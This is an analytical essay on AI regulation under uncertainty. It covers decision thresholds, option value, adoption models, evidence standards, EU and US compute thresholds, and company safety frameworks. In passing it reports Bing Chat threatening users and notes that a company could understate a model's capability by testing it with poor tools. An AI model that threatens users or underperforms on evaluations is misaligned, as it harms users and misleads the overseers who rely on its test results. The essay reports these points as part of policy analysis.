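Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *E* the cost of acting too early and *F* the cost of acting too late. A regulator who restricts the model loses *E* if it turns out harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) · *E*. If the regulator leaves the model alone, the expected loss is *p* · *F*. Restricting is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which happens when

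*p* > *E* / (*E* + *F*)

Suppose that a needless restriction costs 1 and a missed danger costs 19. The bar is then 1/20, or 5%, and the regulator should restrict a model that is 94% likely to be harmless. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example. Nobody has measured *E* or *F* for AI.)

*F* includes only harm that the restriction would have prevented. If the restriction would stop half of the harm, *F* falls to 9.5 and the bar rises to about 9.5%, so a regulator needs stronger evidence to justify a less effective rule.

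Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that forecasters give warnings for 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would give warnings for 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. A warning therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 31% (80 of 260), and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 2.7% (20 of 740).

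The forecast is useful even though more than two-thirds of its warnings are false alarms. A regulator with a 5% threshold would restrict only the models that get a warning, for an average loss of 0.56 per model. The average loss would be 0.90 if it restricted every model and 1.90 if it restricted none.

So far the regulator has had to act now or never. Suppose instead that the regulator can find out whether the model is dangerous by waiting, but that the delay causes a loss of a quarter of *F* if it is. The regulator now compares *E* with 4.75 instead of 19, so the probability of danger needed to justify acting immediately rises to 1/5.75, or about 17%. A warning is still enough to justify acting immediately, but a regulator who has no forecast and must rely on the 10% should now wait.

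The answer changes if acting too early and acting too late are equally harmful. The probability needed to justify acting is then 50%, or 80% if the regulator can wait on the same terms, and a warning does not raise the probability to either level.

| Probability of danger | *F* = 19 × *E*, now or never | *F* = 19 × *E*, can wait | *F* = *E*, now or never | *F* = *E*, can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
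| 31% (warning) | Restrict | Restrict | Leave alone | Wait |
| 10% (no forecast) | Restrict | Wait | Leave alone | Wait |
| 2.7% (no warning given) | Leave alone | Wait | Leave alone | Wait |

When *E* equals *F*, this forecast is useless because the regulator does the same thing whatever the forecasters report. In the now-or-never case, the forecasters would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 20% to below 9% before a warning changed the regulator's decision.

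More generally, if the regulator must act now or never, this forecast affects the decision only when *F* is between 2.25 and 36 times *E*. Below that range, a warning is too weak to justify a restriction, and above it, the regulator should restrict even without a warning. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are about equally bad and someone who thinks a missed danger is 100 times worse will therefore disagree about policy even if they accept the same forecast, and a small improvement in its accuracy won't resolve the disagreement.

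The harm from waiting is also open to dispute. A quarter of *F* might be reasonable for a danger that builds up gradually, such as fraud. But if the first sign of a danger is the full disaster, the harm from waiting is all of *F*, and the threshold returns to 5%.

### Option value and decisions that cannot be undone

Waiting to act is worth more when the action can't be undone. The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains it with a two-period model.

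Suppose a government could build in a valley now and make a profit of 2 in the first period. In the second period, the buildings have an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of causing a net loss of 20. Nobody can restore the valley afterwards. The second period is worth 4 on average (8 − 4), so building now is worth 6 in total.

If the government waits, it gives up the first-period gain of 2. But if it learns by the second period which case is true, it will build only if the news is good, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8. Waiting is better, even though building immediately looks profitable in both periods.

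A planner who overlooked the chance to learn would value waiting at 4 instead of 8 and would build too soon. The difference is the *quasi-option value*, the benefit of being able to use later information before making a permanent choice. If the first-period profit were 5 instead of 2, building now would be worth 9, which is more than waiting. Arrow and Fisher were clear that an irreversible project can still be a good one.

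The OECD points out that this reasoning applies only if the government can learn more by waiting, in addition to there being uncertainty and irreversibility. If the government would know no more in the second period than it does now, it would gain nothing by waiting.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, but a developer that holds them back for three months can still publish them later. This is a strong argument for acting early, provided that someone uses the three months to test the model.

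But restrictions can be hard to undo too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting early. A policy against pollution can also commit a society to costs it never recovers, such as spending on equipment that power stations have to install, and this favours waiting.

In Pindyck's simplest model, the government commits to the whole cost of the policy when it adopts it, and the harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a level of harm at which the policy is worth adopting. Because of the uncertainty, the government should wait until harm is higher than that, by a factor of *g*/(*g* − 1). If harm has no upward or downward trend,

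*g* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*s*²)

where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *s* is the yearly volatility of the harm. With a discount rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, *g* is 2, so harm has to be twice as large as the ordinary analysis requires. With volatility of 40%, it has to be about 3.7 times as large. This is a different argument from Brainard's, in which uncertainty about a policy's effect was a reason to do less of it now.

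AI rules can have permanent costs of this kind. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) cites evidence that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A later change in the law might bring the inventors back, but patients would have missed some years of better implants. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) write that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead.

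Laws also tend to stay in place after they stop making sense. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the figure would have required another bill. The US Congress is even slower, with only 27 of its bills becoming law in 2023.

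A ban on regulation can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress might not have passed a federal law to replace the state laws.

Irreversibility can therefore be a reason for or against acting early. It supports a short delay before releasing model weights, but counts against a permanent licensing system designed around this year's models. An expiry date would make some restrictions easier to undo, though a company that has closed a research programme may not restart it when the rule expires.

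### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Two economic models give different answers about how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors already using it can't switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's power.

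In their numerical example, the probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster starts at 20%. If it will, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without one lowers the probability, but slowly, to about 16% after 5 years and 8% after 20.

A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster that year (1% at the start), times the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology (one half), times the total future loss from being stuck. The least dangerous sectors switch first. All sectors have switched after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

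A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because if a sector gets stuck with it, the losses grow as fast as the technology does. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that grows 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year value, while one that grows 3.8% a year adds up to 500 times. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits are far in the future.

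The 60-year figure shouldn't be taken as advice about AI. It is so high partly because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman also start the two technologies at equal quality, so there is nothing to gain from switching at first. With their numbers in the paper's equation, no sector switches for the first 9 years at the faster growth rate, or the first 18 at the slower one. And they assume very large damage, between one and five times what a sector produces. When damage is smaller than the benefits, in their model it is best to adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

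They urge caution about their results, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their case for some regulation depends less on the numbers. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt AI too quickly, and the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful. A single tax on AI can't correct the order in which sectors adopt it. A government can do better by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting the others adopt it freely.

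In this model, people learn about the danger over time, regardless of how much they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that experts can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans calls learning without use "lab learning" and asks what happens if people have to use AI to discover its harms.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 4 if AI turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, society should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%.

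If the chance that AI is harmful is 27%, using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.08 on average but reveals whether it is harmful. If society can stop using AI when it proves harmful, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66. The total is about 0.58, so a planner who expects AI to do slightly more harm than good should still try it.

If society can't stop using AI once it starts, using it everywhere isn't worth the risk. Using it in about 45% of the economy is still worthwhile, because that gives a fair chance of discovering any harm and limits how much of the economy is stuck with AI. A more optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 20%, would use AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn from using it. When use is irreversible and people learn from it, this planner should start with about 69% of the economy.

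Gans's general results show how a chance to learn changes the best amount of early use:

| How people learn | Use can be reversed | Use cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More early use | Less for an optimist, often more for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Economists had this argument about land long before they had it about AI. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that an oil company may have to drill some wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. But they thought most environmental questions could be answered without development, as when biologists study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting down the forest. When people do have to develop a resource to learn about it, a small amount of development, such as a few exploratory wells, may be enough.

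Evaluators can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into a network, although the Hugging Face incident showed that such tests carry some risk. But they can't learn from laboratory tests how chatbots affect a generation of schoolchildren. Gans expects AI to make schoolwork harder to assess, which may discourage students, but also to offer them new kinds of personal teaching. It may take years to see which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of where a change may be impossible to reverse. These points suggest trying AI in some schools before introducing it in all of them.

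Gans's argument is much weaker for catastrophes. If the damage is 100 times the benefit, a planner should go ahead with reversible use only when the chance of harm is below about 1.9%, compared with 1% if there is nothing to learn. Even the higher threshold applies only if society can stop the damage after one period, which would not help the victims of an engineered pandemic. Learning from use is more reasonable for job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which are Gans's main concerns.

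### What counts as enough evidence

In a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argue that the standard of proof should rise with the size of the commitment, and that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This fits the decision rule, which requires stronger evidence for a restriction that would do more harm if mistaken. They also want to know the *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

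The main objection to acting on observed capabilities is that the available evidence is distorted. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, so other developers could not learn from it.

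Researchers also know more about harms that are easy to measure. They can quickly tell whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect and can remain after training has removed the obvious kind. There is no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

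Industries have exploited demands for proof before. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also note that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 proposal had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the proposal did not disclose these ties.

Bommasani and co-authors have a fair reply in their 2025 version, where they acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to delay regulation, and list their own outside interests. They also ask governments to produce evidence through testing before release, wider disclosure, reports of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers. Biased evidence is a good reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular restriction would work.

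People may demand evidence because they want to get the policy right or because they want no policy at all. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, suggests telling them apart by asking what finding would be enough and what should follow from it. A sincere sceptic can name a test result that would justify a restriction. But Transformer warns that a law written only after such a result might take another 24 months.

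### Information duties and restrictions

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A *restriction* limits what a developer may do with a model, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. An *information duty* makes the developer record or report something, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. (They call these "substantive" and "process" regulation, though the second also covers other rules about how developers work.) They agree with their opponents that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a restriction, but they think it is a reason to introduce an information duty sooner, because the duty produces the evidence.

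The decision rule shows why the two need different standards. Suppose that an information duty costs a hundredth as much as a restriction, or 0.01, and that earlier knowledge of a danger prevents only 5% of the harm, or 0.95. The bar is then 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. In the earlier example, the probability of danger was 2.7% even when forecasters gave no warning. The duty would therefore be worth having whether they gave one or not. (These figures are invented too.)

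Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this sort. Governments could make developers register their most advanced models, assess the risks, pay for an independent assessment, report serious incidents and record how much computing power they use. Governments could also protect employees who report violations. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 as fully in place in the European Union. Britain and the United States each had only one, a government institute for testing AI. California and New York have since passed laws that make developers publish their safety policies.

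Requiring every developer to keep the same records would also largely remove a disadvantage for companies that look hard for problems. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a faulty design can be used against the company in court. A company that looks for problems and records them may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't look.

Critics worry about the burden of regulation, especially since governments tend to add requirements over time. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to meet the most expensive requirements, such as risk assessments. Winter and Bullock similarly estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have made about five companies send one email every few months. These replies are convincing for large developers,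 but a small company that has to pay for an outside assessment would notice the cost.

Another objection is that reports will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that if they do, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The more serious problem is that reports can go unread or contain very little information, and then even a low cost is wasted. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's records with its competitors', which would give companies a reason to do the work properly. This could help after an accident, but to prevent one, an agency also needs the power to act on the reports and staff who understand them.

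### Can unreliable probabilities guide policy?

The decision rule requires a probability, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply one for the worst risks. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that clear evidence of an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival, might come too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, which is why they spend little on preparing for an alien invasion. Forecasters have no past cases of AI causing extinction to check their estimates against, so a precise number can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

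The forecasting record gives this argument some support, since forecasts of harm are much harder to score than forecasts of test results. If reasonable estimates of a danger range from 0.1% to 30%, a 5% threshold can't settle whether to act, because some of those estimates fall below it and others above.

But numbers too unreliable to justify a restriction are also too unreliable to show that it is unnecessary. Doing nothing is also a choice for a government, and with *E* at 1 and *F* at 19, it is the right one only if the danger is less than 5% likely.

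Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the two choices don't start out equal, because in their view a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would rule out a large share of existing law, and notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. Uncertainty may affect which rule is sensible and how a court reviews it, but it does not prevent a government from acting.

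Tokson also thinks experts can roughly estimate the risk by breaking it into steps. They can ask how likely AI is to become much more capable than people, how likely such a system is to pursue goals that people don't share, and how likely it would then be to cause extinction. Each step has some precedent. For the last, Tokson points to the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out.

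This makes the estimate less arbitrary but not very precise. If the probability of each step could be anything from 10% to 50%, the product ranges from 0.1% to 12.5%, which again includes the 5% bar.

Tokson's other proposal, a *maximin* strategy, depends less on numbers. A government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, the worst result of restricting a model is a loss of 1, and the worst result of leaving it alone is a loss of 19. Maximin therefore recommends the restriction if the loss of 19 has any probability above zero.

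Taken literally, maximin would also recommend preparing for the aliens. Tokson avoids this by applying it only when the chance of catastrophe is more than trivial, but judging that requires a rough estimate of the probability. Tokson can reply that it is easier to tell whether a risk is trivial than whether it is 2% or 8%, and he cites a survey in which most AI experts put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more.

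Winter and Bullock raise a harder problem for maximin, which is that restricting AI could also end in catastrophe. A powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restricted it. If both policies have a terrible worst case, maximin gives little guidance, and the government has to consider how likely each worst case is.

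Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They favour *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. For example, secure software protects against human hackers as well as AI, and companies that sell DNA can check their customers whether or not those customers had a chatbot's help.

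In the decision rule, resilience lowers *F*. If better defences cut *F* from 19 to 4, the threshold for a restriction rises from 5% to 20%, and a government can leave many more models unrestricted. Gans reaches the related conclusion that when people learn by using AI and can reverse that use, a society that can limit the damage has less need to rush to use it just to learn what the damage is.

Resilience falls short because some dangers have no good defence yet and many defences take years to build. A government also needs a rough forecast to choose which defences to build first. Supporters of resilience can fairly reply that restrictions need a forecast too, and that money spent on secure software is less likely to be wasted if the forecast is wrong.

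### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock try to base a programme for government on option value. They would avoid heavy restrictions for now and build the ability to impose good ones later. They reason that AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows which rules it will need. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

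Their list includes reporting duties, whistleblower protections, better-paid technical staff, government testing and stronger security at AI companies. They would also let agencies update legal definitions, so that changing a figure like the one in SB 1047 would not require a new law.

Most of these measures cost public money and do little to slow AI development. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on them, arguing that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. This goes too far, because a government could use the same argument for nearly any project connected with AI, and the money could do good elsewhere. A more modest proposal, that governments hire the staff and pay for the tests they will probably need, does not depend on this argument.

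A common objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They point to the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Most of their proposals would help an agency understand AI without giving it much more power to punish a company. But the agency would still need legal authority to hold back a dangerous model, and that power is harder to safeguard against abuse.

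Advocates of stricter rules worry about the opposite, that governments will prepare instead of acting. Preparation helps only if governments use it in time. In the earlier example, a regulator who could learn the truth by waiting still had to act immediately once the probability passed 17%. Winter and Bullock agree that stronger rules may become necessary if transformative AI is close and serious risks are starting to appear. Waiting for such signs would work for a danger that emerges in stages, as hacking ability has so far. If a danger gave no early signs, even a well-prepared government would have to decide based on a forecast.

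## Thresholds in laws and company policies

Legislators and AI companies have written rules that mix forecasts with observations. Most of these rules use something that is easy to measure early, such as the size of a training run, as a sign of capabilities that nobody has tested yet. The rules differ in what the developer then has to do and in who has to correct the error when the sign is misleading.

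### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of widespread harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under the current text of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

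*Article 52* requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) ask them to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins. For example, a developer planning to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would expect to use 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10^25. It would have to notify the Commission based on its plan, before there was a model to observe.

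The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now examine models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A developer that disagrees with the presumption can argue that its model is weaker than the compute suggests. Under the guidelines, it can support this with test results or, if the model is unfinished, with forecasts of test results based on smaller training runs. The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it. Safeguards such as filters don't take a powerful model out of the class, though they help the developer meet its duties. If the Commission accepts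 the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The opposite mistake, missing a powerful model that took less compute, is harder to correct. Its developer has no compute figure to report, so the Commission must find and designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties begin only when the developer learns of the decision. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. With either mistake, the developer knows the most about the model, but it has a reason to come forward only when the rules wrongly cover the model.

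Another difficulty is that high-impact capabilities are defined as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects this level to rise over time. A developer could therefore argue that its model no longer belongs in the class because competitors have overtaken it, even if the model is still just as able to help an attacker break into a network.

A fixed compute figure has the reverse problem, because more models pass it every year. The experts who led work on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission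 had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary and lets it do so without a new law. The figure was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026.

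Anderljung and Korinek (2024) foresaw this in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They supported compute thresholds as a first step, but warned that governments would have to keep adjusting the figure because compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. Raising the threshold to 10^26 now would be risky. It would free many developers of ordinary models, but Kaplan's figures show that most of the Claude models released in 2026 would also no longer be covered by the presumption. Keeping the lower figure and deciding challenges quickly seems better, because developers of weak models can at least explain why they should be exempt.

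Regulators could also measure behaviour. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a Commission collection, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. If duties apply only when a model both meets a capability trigger and fails a safety benchmark, regulators will tend to act late, as the ECB did in 2021 when it waited for both its forecast and underlying inflation to meet its conditions. If either result is enough, the rule will cover more dangerous models but also more harmless ones.

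### The code of practice and its forecasting duty

The EU has gone further with a code of practice that requires signatories to forecast their own progress. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

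The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each company that signs it to divide every major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, be defined by what a model can do, and include at least one that the company's models have not reached. The company must then estimate when it expects to have a model in a higher tier than any its current models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

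For example, a company whose best model has reached the second of four cyber tiers might estimate a 20% chance of reaching the third by next June and a 60% chance by next December. This estimate mainly gives the company and the EU's AI Office time to prepare, since the company must also describe in advance which safeguards each tier would need. It does not require the company to stop anything.

Another part of the chapter does let a forecast delay a release. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before going ahead, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access. The chapter does not define "soon", so companies have a lot of room to interpret it.

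Companies must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the test, abilities the test failed to bring out and safeguards that people get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. Under the code, companies that are unsure should act at a lower level of capability, whereas a central bank in Brainard's model makes a smaller move when it is unsure of its policy's effects. The model gives equal weight to misses above and below the target, but the code treats a missed danger as worse than an unnecessary precaution.

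A company corrects its estimates as it learns more. It must review its whole safety framework at least once a year after releasing a model, consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update. It must also try to collect information after release that would improve its timeline estimates. AI regulators lack a forecasting record like that of central banks, but the AI Office could slowly build one by keeping the old estimates and comparing them with what happened.

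Signatories have also discussed pooling their forecasts to get a view of the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Pooling would reduce the effect of one company's unusual forecast and might make companies more willing to share. It would not help much if they all underestimated progress, as most AI forecasters have. Companies may also favor late dates, because an early date invites awkward questions from the AI Office.

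### California and New York

American states require less. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing.

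SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains which capabilities it thinks could lead to a catastrophe and how it tests for them. The law describes a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it lets each company choose its own capability thresholds.

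California uses compute and revenue to decide which developers must write a policy, and the policy sets out what they will do when a test shows a dangerous capability. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

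New York's RAISE Act has moved toward the same design. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute and forbade them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, who adopted them in 2026. The law now sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it no longer includes the ban on release. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee companies, which will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

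Much of the work of complying with SB 53 overlaps with what companies do for the EU. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that marks which passages come from the European code and which from SB 53, so that a developer can use one document for both.

The revenue test is a reasonable way to identify companies that can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A company with a powerful model and few customers would be exempt from most of the duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also remain exempt from them for up to a year after it passes the limit.

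SB 53's compute threshold looks worse after Kaplan's disclosure. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under the law, however capable it is, so no report is required when it comes out. Anthropic may voluntarily publish the same information about such models, but the law was meant to require disclosure.

California has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate models, so no agency can add a model that falls below the threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to change them.

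A compute threshold as high as 10^26 would make sense for a licensing system that could delay a product for months. It is harder to defend for duties this light, which can be worth imposing even when the chance of danger is about 1%. The revenue test already protects small developers, which is the usual argument for a high threshold. California could therefore lower the threshold to 10^25 and still exempt most of the companies it wants to protect.

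### If a capability appears, then a safeguard applies

SB 53 relies on company policies, which are mostly sets of conditional commitments. A simple commitment might be that if a model can substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will release it only with strong protection against theft and filters that block requests for such help.

The company has to decide which capabilities to worry about, predict which safeguards will be good enough against a model it has not built, choose a test that shows whether the condition holds, and decide what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

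Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists written policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that some policies specify the safeguards a model will need once it reaches a threshold. Others require the company to assess the remaining risk after adding safeguards and then decide whether a release is responsible. The first kind is easier for outsiders to check, but it depends more on having chosen the right safeguards years earlier.

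To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, companies usually begin with cheap tests. They compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, they can often stop there. If it doesn't, they look for a *bottleneck*, a skill that an attacker would need and the model can't supply, such as practical laboratory work. If they find no bottleneck, they can simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much better novices do with the model than without it. Each successive step gives stronger evidence but costs more and takes longer.

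Comparing a new model with an older one works less well when the new one has a different kind of capability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can help with laboratory work in a new way, for instance through images. Such a model might need thorough testing even if its general scores are below those of the best models.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

Capability tests can be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

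One of its experiments shows why the result was so unclear. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so at the extremes the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The scores also don't show whether people could carry out their plans, which is much harder than writing them.

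The new safeguards included filters for dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic kept open the possibility of removing them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without proof that the model had reached that level.

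These decisions were less disruptive than holding a model back. Anthropic found in a research test that an earlier version of its filters increased computing use by 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. If a needless safeguard does this little harm and a missed biological danger could kill thousands of people, a very low probability of danger is enough to justify the safeguard. The same reasoning would not justify cancelling Claude Opus 4, because a needless cancellation would do far more harm.

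Requiring companies to act unless they can rule out a danger also gives them a reason to develop better tests, because an unclear result then costs them money. If they had to act only when a test proved that a model was dangerous, an unclear result would let them go ahead without safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek argued in 2024 for putting this burden of proof on companies, on the grounds that the risks are high and companies know far more about their models than regulators do.

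But the company could rule the danger out too easily, by giving the model poor tools and reporting the low score. So the rule works only if somebody checks that the company seriously tried to get the model to succeed. The EU's code requires this effort and asks companies to document it. The rule could also keep safeguards in place indefinitely if applied too strictly, because no test can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm.

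Companies can rewrite their own policies, as Anthropic has. When it released Claude Opus 4, its policy committed it to hold back any model whose required safeguards were not ready. A third version, adopted in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, makes fewer firm promises to stop alone, and adds regular public reports on risk. Designing such commitments well and keeping them under pressure are separate problems.

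### Warning levels below the danger level

A company that waits until a model has a dangerous capability may have no time left to build safeguards. Some policies, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, therefore set an *early-warning level*, a weaker test result at which the company starts to prepare. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its warning level for hacking but had not reached the "critical capability level", where the risk would become severe without further safeguards. The company thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

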